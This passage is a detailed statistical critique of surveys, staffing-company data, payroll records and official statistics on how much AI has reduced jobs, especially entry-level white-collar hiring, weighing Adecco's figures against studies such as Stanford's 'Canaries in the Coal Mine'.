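Adecco's figures on job loss differ even more from those in other surveys. In the 2024 edition of its survey, which covered 35,000 workers in 27 countries, 13% said they had lost their jobs because of AI. Two years later, Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 employed American adults a similar question. About 3% said yes, according to his Fortune article, *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026).

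According to the blog post *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026), YouGov ran the survey from 30 July to 4 August. YouGov asked people whether they had lost a job due to AI since 2023, for example because their previous tasks had been automated. Between 3% and 4% weren't sure. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about one point, but YouGov's panel is not a random sample, so the true error is likely to be larger.

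The dates make the difference harder to explain, because AI was much less capable in 2024 than in 2026 and people had had less time to lose a job to it. Differences between countries don't explain much of it either. For both figures to be right, workers in the rest of Adecco's 27 countries would have had to lose jobs to AI at more than four times the American rate, and two years earlier.

How Adecco's respondents understood the question probably matters more. They could have taken "because of AI" to include a warehouse robot or a self-service checkout, and the published finding has no start date. Dixon's question had both a start date and an example, which tend to keep people from interpreting a question too broadly.

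Careless answers are another likely cause, and they distort results most when an experience is rare. If 3% of a sample had lost a job to AI and one in ten of the others carelessly ticked "yes", the survey would show nearly 13%. Wrong "no" answers would hardly matter, because so few people should have said yes. In Dixon's survey, a true share of 1% would appear as 3% if just one in fifty of the others wrongly said yes.

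Adecco Group's report on the 2024 edition also compares the 13% of workers who said they had lost a job to AI with the 8% of people who "were worrying about this" in 2023. The comparison is strange because the first figure counts people who say something has happened to them, while the second counts people who feared that it might. It would also mean that more workers had lost a job to AI by 2024 than had worried about it a year earlier, which is hard to believe.

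SmarterArticles calculates that Dixon's 3% would be roughly 4.9 million people, since about 163 million Americans had jobs in September 2026. That is more than forty times the number of job cuts that American employers publicly attributed to AI in the first nine months of the year. Dixon's question covers a longer period, and employers have reasons to keep quiet about AI, but these may not fully explain so large a gap. Adecco's 13% would be about 21 million people.

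Gallup's result is much lower still. Revell (2026), in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, reports that only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. That is a share of people who lost a job, while Dixon's 3% is a share of everyone in work. If one worker in ten had been laid off, Gallup's result would amount to one worker in a thousand.

The wording of the questions accounts for some of this. Gallup asked for the main reason, and 15% of laid-off workers gave restructuring, while cost-cutting and economic conditions each got 11%. A company that reorganises a department around AI will probably tell the people who leave that it is restructuring. SmarterArticles also cites a ResumeGenius survey of 1,000 laid-off Americans, in which 53% believed AI or automation had contributed to their job loss, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it. So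 the share of laid-off people who blame AI ranges from 1% to 53%, depending on whether pollsters ask for the main cause or for any suspected contribution.

All these answers depend on a judgement that most workers can't make with much confidence. Dixon acknowledges this, and that everyone in his sample had a job. The 3% therefore excludes anyone who lost a job to AI in 2024 and never found another, and anyone who was never hired in the first place. Dixon also found that 6% had got a job created by AI and 9% an AI-related promotion. The same limit affects these results, because a survey of people in work will find a higher rate of promotion than a survey of everyone who was in work three years ago.

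Dixon's 3% is the most useful of these numbers because the question is clear and the sample covers workers in general. It fits Machuel's claim that large-scale job losses from AI have not appeared. Adecco's 13% contradicts that claim, and Machuel doesn't mention it in the article. Leaving it out was reasonable, because the figure is almost certainly too high. But Adecco published it as a key finding and used the same kind of survey for the 19%.

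### What executives believe about their workers

In a May 2026 study, Adecco Group reports that 39% of the 2,000 top executives it surveyed believe employees would be comfortable working with AI agents, while 70% of workers say they are ready to do so. Adecco concludes that the workforce may be readier than leaders assume.

According to Adecco Group's *AIにない人間ならではの価値* (2026), the Japanese edition of the full report, executives in 13 countries answered the survey in December 2025 and January 2026, with quotas by age and sex. Of the 2,000 respondents, 1,702 were men, and 45% worked for companies with more than 5,000 employees. The sample included 300 executives from the United States and 250 each from Australia and Japan, but none from China, India or Latin America.

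The 70% comes from Adecco's 2025 worker survey, and only from the 9,928 respondents who were not managers. Adecco asked them how comfortable they were with working alongside AI agents, and asked the executives how far they agreed that employees would be comfortable with it. The executives therefore had to sum up the views of thousands of people in one answer. An executive who correctly believed that 70% of the staff would be comfortable might agree, or might choose the middle of the scale because the other 30% is a lot of unhappy people. If enough executives chose the middle, only 39% would agree even though all of them knew the facts.

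So the 31-point difference suggests that many executives are unsure how staff would react, but it doesn't measure how far they misjudge their workers.

This result is also hard to reconcile with Mercer's. The employees Mercer surveyed think leaders underestimate the emotional strain of AI, while the executives Adecco surveyed seem, if anything, to expect more discomfort than workers report. Both can be true if the strain and the discomfort are about different things. A bookkeeper may be happy to hand invoices to an AI agent and still worry about what will happen to the bookkeeping department next year. An executive who asks only about the software won't hear about that worry. But leaders who expect discomfort and do nothing about it don't lack understanding, so Fortune's headline would be wrong about them.

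Adecco Group surveyed 37,500 workers in 2025, and the 9,928 non-managers are only 26% of that total. If that count covers the whole survey, nearly three quarters of the "workers" were managers of some kind, far more than in an ordinary workforce. Adecco may instead have counted only the 13 countries in the executive study, in which case the share of non-managers would be higher. The difference matters because a survey about bosses means something different if most of the respondents are bosses themselves. A high share of managers could also help explain why AI use in Adecco's panel is so high, since managers are more likely to have office jobs.

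Another result on the same page of the report is also evidence that the sample included many managers. Only 30% of the non-managers expected AI agents in their company's workflows within a year, while UNLEASH gave 55% for all workers in the 2025 survey. If both figures are right and the 9,928 were all the non-managers in the sample, 64% of the managers expected agents. Only 45% of top executives did, although executives decide whether to buy them. Some of that difference is probably because the executive survey was later and covered fewer countries.

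### Where the article's 36% and 39% come from

The article's figures of 36% for explaining AI's opportunities to staff and 39% for involving workers in redesigning jobs almost certainly come from this executive study, although Machuel places them among worker results. Adecco's May announcement gives both percentages in one sentence, in the same order, and EconoTimes mentions neither in its account of the worker survey.

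The 36% figure comes from executives rating a statement that their talent strategy shows employees that AI will create new opportunities and not replace them. Adecco Group's *The human premium*, the English web page for the study, stays close to this wording, saying that 36% of talent strategies demonstrate it. In the article, Machuel rewords it as a statement about explaining. An executive who plans to replace 200 call-centre workers can't honestly agree with the original statement, however well the company communicates. Some of the other 64% may therefore be companies that decline to make a promise they don't expect to keep.

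The 39% comes from a question about which changes are taking place in the company's leadership model. One possible answer was that leaders involve employees directly in redesigning jobs to make roles more flexible. A company that has long done this might not report it as a change, so the true share of companies that involve workers could be higher than 39%.

Executives' wish to look good has the opposite effect, since few like to admit that they leave their employees out. In Adecco's study, 40% of executives said they had clearly communicated to employees how AI would affect their roles and careers, while Gallup found that only 26% of US employees had heard a clear plan from their organisation. The countries and questions differ, and Adecco's executives run larger companies, so the 14-point gap is at most a rough indication of the effect. But if workers had answered the questions behind the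 36% and the 39%, the results might well have been lower, which would have made Machuel's argument look stronger.

Executives' answers also differ widely by country. The share who say their strategy shows that AI will bring opportunities is 36% overall, with 52% in Australia, 35% in Germany and 24% in Italy. Adecco surveyed only 100 executives in Italy, but the margin of error for a random sample of that size would be about 8 points, which is too small to explain the gap with Australia.

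Only 31% of executives said their company's leadership has enough AI skills and knowledge to understand the risks and opportunities. This figure is closer to Fortune's headline than the empathy figure is, and it comes from the leaders themselves. Meinen and Mulherin report that half of 102 HR chiefs in a Gallup discussion group were not confident that managers could guide employees in using AI. The group is small and was not chosen at random, but its members have direct knowledge of their companies' managers.

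### What employers expect to happen to staff

Executives' expectations about jobs sound much more alarming than the workers' reports. According to TechRadar's *'AI alone is not enough'*, Mercer's 2026 study found that 99% of executives expect AI and automation to reduce headcount within two years. Mercer chose more favorable results for both of its announcements and left this finding out, so its exact wording has to come from press accounts.

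Those accounts disagree on what the 99% figure means. Madhyamam writes that 99% expect "at least some" job losses. That group would include an executive who runs a company of 20,000 people and expects AI to remove five jobs, so such a high figure is unsurprising. TechRadar writes in its headline that the executives are "getting ready for layoffs", and in its summary that they are preparing to cut staff. But executives can expect fewer jobs without preparing layoffs, because a company can shrink by not replacing people who retire or resign. The headlines also refer to CEOs, although Mercer surveyed 825 leaders from the whole top tier of management.

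According to Mercer's own announcement, 65% of executives expect to redeploy or reskill between 11% and 30% of their workforce because of AI within two years. This figure is more informative than the 99% because it gives an idea of scale. It also fits Machuel's view that AI changes jobs more than it removes them, as long as the executives carry out their plans.

These findings are consistent with Dixon's 3%, because he asked workers about the past three years and Mercer asked executives about the next two. But the executives' answers are a reason not to assume that job losses will stay low.

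The World Economic Forum's estimate that 59 out of every 100 workers will need training by 2030 also comes from employers. The Forum surveyed more than 1,000 of them for its *Future of Jobs Report 2025* and scaled their answers to a workforce of 100 people. Machuel cites the estimate in an argument about AI, but the employers considered every reason skills might change, including new environmental rules and an ageing population. They also answered before most of them had seen an AI agent do useful work, so the estimate could now be too low.

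Needing training can mean anything from a two-hour course to a new profession. It is more informative that employers don't expect to train 11 of the workers who need it, nearly a fifth of the total. The real share could be higher, because companies that say they will train someone in the next five years may still cut the budget in a bad year.

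## What Adecco's placement records show about hiring

A staffing company's records show whom employers have already taken on, whereas executives' answers are forecasts. Machuel reports that in Adecco's records from 23 markets over nine months, entry-level placements in AI-exposed functions fell by 2.2% from a year earlier, while demand for highly skilled white-collar workers rose by 28%.

### Placements, demand and missing definitions

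The first figure counts placements and the second measures "demand", which may be different. If a client asks Adecco for ten data engineers and Adecco finds six, demand is ten and placements are six. Adecco reports the two separately to investors. In Adecco Group's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Machuel said that demand from the largest clients was 20% higher than a year earlier and filled positions were up 25%. For highly skilled workers, who are harder to find, placements could just as easily lag behind demand.

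Adecco's accounts make it hard to believe that the 28% counts hires, though Machuel may have changed his wording only to avoid repeating "placements". Two parts of the group specialise in skilled office workers, and neither grew much. Revenue at Akkodis fell by 1% in the first quarter and rose by 1% in the second, according to Adecco Group's *Q2 2026 Results* (2026) and the earlier call. Revenue at LHH's professional recruitment business fell by 6% and then rose by 1% over the same two quarters. If these units had placed 28% more people, their revenue would have risen much more, unless fees had collapsed.

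The extra hires could have come through the main Adecco business, which grew by 6.6% in both quarters, or the category could be so small that a 28% rise barely affects revenue. It seems more likely that the 28% rise was in clients' requests, and that Adecco has not filled all of them.

The figure for skilled workers also covers functions that aren't exposed to AI. Akkodis' consulting revenue from aerospace and defence rose by 22% in the first quarter. If a defence supplier hires an engineer because a government has ordered more aircraft, that engineer presumably counts as a highly skilled white-collar worker, even though the hire is unrelated to AI.

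Machuel doesn't define his categories where he gives the figures. Adecco Group's July release said that entry-level and routine knowledge work faces the greatest change, but didn't say there which functions count as exposed or where entry level ends. That boundary can affect the figures. Suppose a bank used to hire analysts straight from university and now asks for two years' experience. Adecco might then count the same job as skilled instead of entry-level. The entry-level figure would fall and the skilled figure would rise, even though the bank hired as many analysts as before.

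Employers seem to be changing junior jobs in this direction. The French edition of PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that "seniorised" AI-exposed entry-level roles have grown by 35% since 2019, while other entry-level roles have declined. "Seniorised" presumably means that employers expect beginners to do work they once gave to more experienced staff. Calling these jobs entry-level doesn't help graduates who can't get them, but the finding suggests that some of Adecco's shift could come from relabelling.

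### How the starting numbers decide the total

We can't tell from −2.2% and +28% whether Adecco's clients are creating more office jobs than they are cutting, because Machuel doesn't give the number of placements in each group a year earlier. Here are two invented cases, which treat the 28% as a rise in placements.

| | Entry-level a year earlier | Highly skilled a year earlier | Change in entry-level | Change in highly skilled | Total change |
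|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10,000 | 5,000 | −220 | +1,400 | +1,180 |
| Case B | 50,000 | 2,000 | −1,100 | +560 | −540 |

Both cases fit Machuel's percentages. The total change is negative if there were more than about 12.7 entry-level placements for every skilled one (28 divided by 2.2). It's hard to guess whether Adecco's ratio is above or below that. Staffing companies place many more juniors than specialists, but most of Adecco's juniors probably work in warehouses and factories, where jobs are not very exposed to AI.

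Even a net gain in placements would do little for beginners. In Case A, 220 beginners don't get a placement, and the 1,400 new placements go to people with skills the beginners don't have yet.

A 2.2% fall is also small in absolute terms. In Case A, one client closing a call centre with 220 junior staff would account for all of it. In Case B, the fall comes to about 48 placements per market over nine months.

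### Hires that Adecco doesn't see

Adecco's records leave out hires that employers make directly or through its rivals, as well as jobs that employers decided not to open. Placements can also make the market look healthier than it is if Adecco gets better at filling requests. At its largest clients, demand grew by 20% and filled positions grew by 25%, so the share of requests that Adecco filled rose by about 4% relative to the year before. If it improved as much with entry-level office jobs, a 2.2% fall in placements would mean that clients' requests fell by about 6%.

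Comparing Adecco with its rivals gives a similar result. Adecco's revenue growth exceeded that of key competitors by 3.65 percentage points in the first quarter and 1.6 points in the second. If that lead also applied to entry-level office work, rivals' placements there would have fallen by roughly 4% to 6%. The two calculations overlap, because Machuel attributes part of the gain in market share to filling vacancies better. By either calculation, the fall in the wider market could be larger than 2.2%, though a lead Adecco won in car factories may not extend to offices.

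If Adecco counts each assignment once, longer assignments reduce the number of placements even when total hours worked stay the same. One temp who stays six months counts as one placement, while two temps who stay three months each count as two. If the average stay rose from 90 to 92 days, placements would fall by 2.2% for the same amount of work.

### How much of the fall is due to AI

We can't tell from the 2.2% fall how much AI contributed, because there is no comparison group. The obvious comparison is with entry-level placements in functions less exposed to AI, such as care or warehouse work. If those rose by 3%, exposed functions did about 5 points worse, and AI would be a plausible cause. If they fell by 5%, exposed functions did better, and a weak economy is probably the cause. Adecco must have this number, and publishing it would help Machuel's argument more than the 28% does.

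Adecco's revenue from temporary work is a poor but usable substitute. It rose by 5% in each of the first two quarters, so exposed entry-level placements lagged behind the rest of the business. But part of that 5% came from higher pay. If pay rose by 3%, the volume of temporary work grew by about 2%, and the gap shrinks to about 4 points. The growth also came largely from industries such as car making and logistics, and a boom in car factories would produce the same gap even without AI.

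The figures for permanent hiring make it harder to blame AI. Adecco Group's *Q1 2026 Results* (2026) reports that revenue from permanent placement fell 7%. It fell 1% in the second quarter, and trend.at reports that it grew again in the third. If that growth was 1%, the average change over the nine months is −2.3%, almost the same as the fall in exposed entry-level placements. The 2.3% would cover permanent jobs at every level, whether or not they are exposed to AI.

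Revenue and placements are different measures, and the match may well be a coincidence. But in May, when an analyst asked about permanent hiring, Machuel attributed its weakness mostly to uncertainty, saying clients "do not want to bet on recruiting permanently". Employers nervous about the economy would probably be especially reluctant to hire beginners.

The mix of countries also affects the total. If a third of the placements were in one country where they fell by 10%, and placements everywhere else rose by 1.7%, the total would still be down 2.2%. Adecco's growth does differ this much between countries. In the second quarter, its main business shrank by 1% in France and grew by 22% in Spain and Portugal.

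In a study of American and European employment, MIT researcher Bagnoli (2026) found that the declines linked to AI exposure were similar in size in both regions once he controlled for shocks to individual firms, such as a lost contract or a failed product. In Europe, the decline was more closely associated with entry-level jobs, while in the United States it was concentrated in large, highly exposed occupations. An average over 23 markets mixes these patterns, and Adecco hasn't said that it corrected for firms that struggled for reasons other than AI.

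A week before his Fortune article, Machuel said that some companies had at first cut entry-level hiring significantly, according to Corriere del Ticino's *L'intelligenza artificiale non sta provocando un calo della domanda di personale* (2026). He said several then realised they might run short of new talent and began to correct their plans.

If so, the nine-month figure could average a steep fall and a recovery. For example, changes of −10%, 0% and +3.4% in three equally large quarters average −2.2%. The same changes in reverse order have the same average, but they would mean that the situation is rapidly getting worse. Quarterly figures would show which happened.

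### Job advertisements in Switzerland

Unlike placements, job advertisements cover employers who never use an agency, but an employer can advertise a job and not fill it, or fill one without advertising it. Adecco and the University of Zurich publish an index of Swiss vacancies that does compare occupations. In the table, the 2025 figures for office staff and managers come from Adecco Group (2025). The others come from *Artificial intelligence begins to weigh on the labor market* (2026) and *Employment* (2026), both on the Swiss government's small-business portal, kmu.admin.ch.

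| Occupations | Period | Change in vacancies on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| General office and secretarial staff | Third quarter 2025 | −24.8% |
| Managers, project and group heads | Third quarter 2025 | −25% |
| Highly qualified IT | 2025 | −18% |
| Highly qualified business | 2025 | −10% |
| Sales, administration and commerce | 2025 | −20% |
| Sales, administration and commerce | Second quarter 2026 | −13% |
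| Highly qualified natural sciences, including engineering | Second quarter 2026 | −18% |
| All occupations | Second quarter 2026 | −0.2% |

Comparing the first two rows suggests that AI was not the only cause of the fall in vacancies for typists and secretaries. Their jobs are very exposed to AI and their vacancies fell by 24.8%, but vacancies for managers fell just as much. In its press release on the index, Adecco Group (2025) describes management roles in this field as less exposed and suggests that reorganisation, efficiency programmes and the economy are behind their decline. Presumably these also affected the secretaries. AI could still have reduced management vacancies indirectly, since a company with fewer clerks needs fewer people to supervise them.

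In the second quarter of 2026, vacancies in sales and administration fell by 13% while the total hardly changed. A downturn that affected everyone equally can't explain that. But vacancies for engineers and scientists fell the most, and the most likely causes are weak exports or cuts in research budgets rather than AI. So exposure to AI is at best one of several things that separate the occupations with falling vacancies from the rest.

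The Swiss index is also hard to reconcile with Machuel's 28%. Vacancies for highly qualified IT and business staff fell in 2025, and those for engineers and scientists were still falling in mid-2026. Adecco warned in the 2025 press release that higher education doesn't necessarily protect people from the impact of AI.

Switzerland is a small country, and Adecco's clients elsewhere may be hiring many more skilled people. Employers may also be turning to agencies for jobs they used to advertise themselves. The 28% may also be partly a rebound from a bad year. If demand falls by 18% and then rises by 28%, it ends only 5% above where it started.

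### Entry-level jobs in New York

The Center for an Urban Future, a nonprofit research group in New York, found a much larger fall than Adecco's 2.2%. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows*, reports that the group found a 49% fall in the city's postings for entry-level computer and mathematical jobs since 2022. That is an average fall of between 15% and 20% a year, depending on whether the data end in 2025 or 2026.

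Wilkins is more cautious about blaming AI than the headline suggests. He points out that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and have been cutting back since. 2022 was close to the peak of that boom, so almost any later year looks bad by comparison. He also thinks it highly unlikely that entry-level jobs would recover if every chatbot disappeared tomorrow.

An earlier report from the same organisation supports his caution. According to Bloomberg's *For young New York job hunters, entry-level roles are vanishing*, the number of available entry-level jobs of all kinds in the city fell by 37% between 2022 and 2024, a loss of nearly 30,000. That implies a drop from about 81,000 to 51,000, or roughly 21% a year.

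The two reports may count jobs differently, but entry-level jobs in general seem to have disappeared at least as fast in those two years as computing jobs did over the longer period. If AI were the main cause, computing would probably have lost jobs much faster than average, and most of the losses would have come after 2024, when AI tools became far more capable.

Paid internships in New York fell from nearly 11,000 in 2019, before the pandemic boom, to just under 7,000 in 2024, so the boom doesn't fully explain the decline either. Employers had become less willing to take on beginners for some other reason, and for much of that period they had no AI system that could do an intern's work.

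The NYC Comptroller's *What Is Going on with NYC Jobs?* reports that the share of working-age adults with jobs in New York City ended 2025 at a record high. The 30,000 lost openings are less than 1% of the city's jobs, too few to change that share much.

### Rival recruiters and graduate unemployment

Adecco's competitors struggled before the recovery of 2026. Swissinfo's *Recruiters’ Results Show Thorny Outlook With Tentative Green Shoots* reported in 2025 that shares in Robert Half, an American recruiter of office staff, had fallen 51% that year. Analysts blamed both AI and business uncertainty for weak white-collar hiring, but didn't say how much each contributed. Investors may also have feared that AI would replace recruiters, so the share price is a poor measure of white-collar hiring.

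The figures for 2026 are better. Key competitors' revenue grew by about 1.7% in the first quarter and 4% in the second, calculated by subtracting Adecco's lead over them from its own revenue growth. That is hard to reconcile with a collapse in hiring, but these companies also do a lot of business in factories and logistics, where a recovery is weak evidence about junior office jobs.

*New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covers a report which found that AI is not the primary or sole cause of graduate unemployment. This finding is weaker than the headline suggests. If a slow economy accounted for 60% of the rise in graduate unemployment and AI for the other 40%, AI would be neither the primary nor the sole cause, but many graduates would still be out of work because of it.

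## What payroll records and official statistics show about hiring

Payroll records can supply the comparison group that Adecco's placement figures lack, because they show workers' occupations and ages whether or not an agency filled the job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Stanford University economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to follow young workers after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They found no sign of widespread job losses across the American economy, but they found a large gap between young workers in AI-exposed jobs and young workers elsewhere.

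### How the Stanford study works

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. Because the firms are fixed, a customer that ADP wins from a rival doesn't show up as new jobs, as it can in Adecco's placements. The sample leaves out start-ups and firms that closed, but the results were similar when firms could enter and leave.

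The authors ranked occupations using ratings that other researchers had produced with GPT-4, which estimate how far a language model could take over each task in an occupation. They combined the ratings into one score per occupation and divided the occupations into five groups. Software developers and customer-service representatives are in the most exposed group, while stock clerks are in the second least exposed.

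Each group contains a fifth of the occupations, but the number of workers varies widely between groups. In November 2022, the most exposed group accounted for 38.3% of workers in the sample and the least exposed for only 6.4%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

A rating based on GPT-4 is now out of date, and it measures what AI could do, not what employers use it for. The researchers therefore tried five other measures. With each one, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed group had fallen by 10% to 13% since November 2022.

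They also used data from the AI company Anthropic on what people ask its model Claude to do. Some users hand a task over completely, which the authors call automation, while others work on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where automation was common, but showed no such pattern where people mostly used AI as a helper. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where working with the model was more common.

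This finding lends some support to Machuel's argument that how companies introduce AI matters. But the data describe occupations, not employers. Customer service may be easier to hand over to AI than nursing regardless of who leads the company, so the finding can't show that better leaders would have hired more beginners.

### What the 19% means

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100).

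The gap is therefore larger than the fall, and nearly half of it is growth that did not occur in exposed jobs. It does not mean that one in five young workers in these jobs lost them.

The comparison also counts a change of occupation twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. In November 2022, 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample had jobs in the two most exposed groups. If five of them had worked as nursing aides instead of customer-service agents, employment in the exposed groups would fall from 57 to 52 and employment in the other groups would rise from 43 to 48. That change alone would produce an 18% gap without putting anyone out of work.

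Exposed jobs actually lost about six of the 57 and other jobs gained about four, so total employment in this age group fell by roughly 2%. Every older age group grew, by as much as 11%. Young workers' employment is about 7% lower than it would be if it had grown at the sample average of 6%. That's a serious loss, but much smaller than 19%.

The researchers also checked whether employers had stopped hiring or had pushed people out. They counted a hire when someone was on a firm's payroll one month but not the month before, and a departure when someone dropped off the payroll from one month to the next. Hiring of young people in exposed jobs fell behind after 2022. Their departures also fell, at least as much as in the least exposed jobs, whereas layoffs would have raised them. Base pay has hardly diverged, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

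Adecco's 2.2% fall in entry-level placements covers one year and measures only the fall itself, so it isn't directly comparable with the 19% figure. The other source's 11% fall over 43 months is about 3.2% a year, which is much closer to Adecco's figure. Both sources support Machuel's statement that entry-level hiring is under real pressure.

### From 13% to 16% to 19%

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a decline of 13% in its first version, in August 2025, and 16% in November. The latest version reports 19%, but that figure measures something different from the first two, so the three together don't show a steady worsening.

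The first two figures came from a statistical model that compares exposure groups within the same firm. If a bank loses a big client and cuts hiring equally across its more and less exposed jobs, the cut doesn't affect the estimates. The 19% comes from comparing totals without this adjustment. Calculated that way, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by 4 percentage points in 11 months.

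The firm-adjusted results did not steadily worsen. The table shows the estimated change for 22-to-25-year-olds relative to the least exposed jobs. The strict model leaves out firms with few young workers. The percentages were converted from log points, a logarithmic scale.

| Version of the study | Choice of firms | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Strict | −11.0% | −10.0% |
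| August 2026 | Strict | −5.2% | −12.0% |
| August 2026 | Loose | −6.6% | −10.7% |

Under the strict rule, the decline in the most exposed jobs halved to 5.2%, which could easily be due to chance. The later estimate also used almost a year more data, matched job titles to exposure ratings better, and filled in missing occupations from workers' own histories. The decline in the second most exposed jobs persisted, and these jobs now do worse than the most exposed ones. That is a little awkward for the AI explanation, although GPT-4's ratings are too rough for the order to mean much.

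Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

The first row also shows 11%, not the 13% reported in headlines. The earlier gaps seem to have been calculated as a share of the smaller group. The November 2025 paper reports a decline of 15 log points, which is 14%, while the published 16% is the less exposed group's lead. Similarly, the gap between 89 and 110 is 24% of 89 but 19% of 110.

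### Other reasons for weak entry-level hiring

Other things besides AI changed for employers around 2022, so the authors tested several rival explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The next table compares employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms the authors could follow since 2018.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
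|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 |
| How often job ads offer remote or hybrid work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and degrees together | −8.0 |

#### Interest rates

Adjusting for interest rates leaves the gap almost unchanged, because the occupations most sensitive to rates include construction, which has little exposure to AI. American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive credit discourages hiring, but the gap kept widening after rates had peaked.

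The paper acknowledges a weakness in this test. Its measure of sensitivity comes from changes in interest rates before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may miss a software company that hired 50 graduates in 2021 with cheap money from investors and now can't raise more.

#### Over-hiring after the pandemic

The pandemic hiring boom was strongest in technology, so the authors removed computer occupations from the data, which barely changed the gap, and then technology firms, which shrank it only slightly.

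Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020. By November 2022 it was back at roughly its old level, and it has since fallen another 17 points. If companies were only correcting a boom, the fall should have stopped at the old level.

This argument is good but not conclusive. A company that hired too many 24-year-olds in 2021 now has too many 29-year-olds, and since few of them are leaving, it may not need beginners for years. Employment among young workers could then fall well below its old level even if AI had no effect.

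The decline was steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19% for the most exposed jobs. This fits an AI effect, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because these states may also have many of the technology companies that over-hired.

#### Outsourcing and remote work

If an employee can do a job from home, someone in a lower-wage country can probably do it too. Beginners may also learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, making them less attractive to hire. But the gap appears even among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

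Other researchers, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that the link with AI weakened considerably when they considered remote work and AI together. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on ADP's payroll records, the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work disappeared. Payroll records are more reliable than self-written profiles, but ADP's customers aren't typical of all employers, so the disagreement is unresolved.

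#### Tax rules

From 2022, an American tax rule stopped companies from deducting the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money. This made hiring programmers more expensive in the short run. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, but the gap has kept widening. The authors didn't test the effect of the tax rule directly, but the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. That seems sufficient, because the rule doesn't easily explain why companies hired fewer people for jobs unrelated to software, such as receptionists.

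#### Education

Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap to 9.1 points, which is barely distinguishable from chance. In the sample that starts in 2021, the gap falls to about 6 points and could be due to chance.

In each of the least exposed occupations, no more than 35% of workers are graduates. The main comparison is therefore largely between graduate and non-graduate jobs, so anything that has hurt young graduates since 2022 would look like an effect of AI. For example, students who studied partly at home during the pandemic may have learned less, and employers may have noticed.

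But the adjustment could remove some of AI's real effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people get from textbooks. The researchers treat the figures with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range. They also found a gap among occupations with few graduates, so education can't be the whole explanation.

#### A general reluctance to hire

Fortune's *Millions of workers are left out* (2025) described a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, in which political uncertainty led many firms not to replace people who quit or retired. Slow hiring is especially bad for young people, because many older workers already have jobs and don't need to be hired. By some measures, unemployment was also rising among young people without a university education.

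Recent figures from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab support the same conclusion. Over the past year, employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell by 5.4% in the jobs most exposed to AI, but it also fell by 3.6% in the least exposed jobs, where AI is unlikely to be the cause.

The Lab also notes that with the broadest adjustments, the declines in exposed jobs become statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier declines probably had other causes. This makes sense, because few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot in early 2023. AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners, but some of the 19% is almost certainly due to something else. If education is a separate explanation and not just another way of measuring exposure, AI may account for half of the gap or less.

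### ADP's customers and the whole country

The gap is much smaller in official data. In the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the Census Bureau, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 2.2 points behind their employment in the least exposed jobs from 2022 to 2024. That difference is within the margin of error. In ADP's payroll records, the gap over the same period was 13.2 points.

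The official survey and ADP's records agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in ADP's records. They disagree on education, health and public administration. In those sectors, employment of young workers grew 24.5 points faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed according to the survey, but 7.4 points more slowly according to ADP. These sectors employ about 24% of young workers in the survey but only 16% in ADP's sample.

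A young worker who would once have joined an insurance company may now do similar work for a hospital. If many people do this, ADP's sample shows a loss of jobs that, across the country, is mostly a shift between employers.

Part of the disagreement comes from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which affects the survey's population weights. Without those weights, the survey's gap is 4.7 points. The survey also ends in 2024, and AI has improved a lot since then. Still, the 19% is not an established fact about all young Americans.

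### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies careers and skills, and RAISE US, a nonprofit, published a study of office work among Americans of all ages. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the two organisations found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would predict.

The researchers projected the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present and got about 33.4 million jobs, about 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. About 700,000 of that gap comes from the fall in employment since April 2023, when there were around 32.6 million white-collar jobs. The other 800,000 or so are jobs that employers would have added if the trend had continued.

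More than half of the shortfall therefore depends on how the trend line is drawn. If growth after 2019 would have been half a percentage point a year slower than the line implies, perhaps because more people were retiring, the shortfall falls to about 350,000. Starting the line in 2010 would exclude the job losses of the financial crisis, which would probably make the line steeper and the shortfall larger.

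The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on any line. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so a general slump can't explain it.

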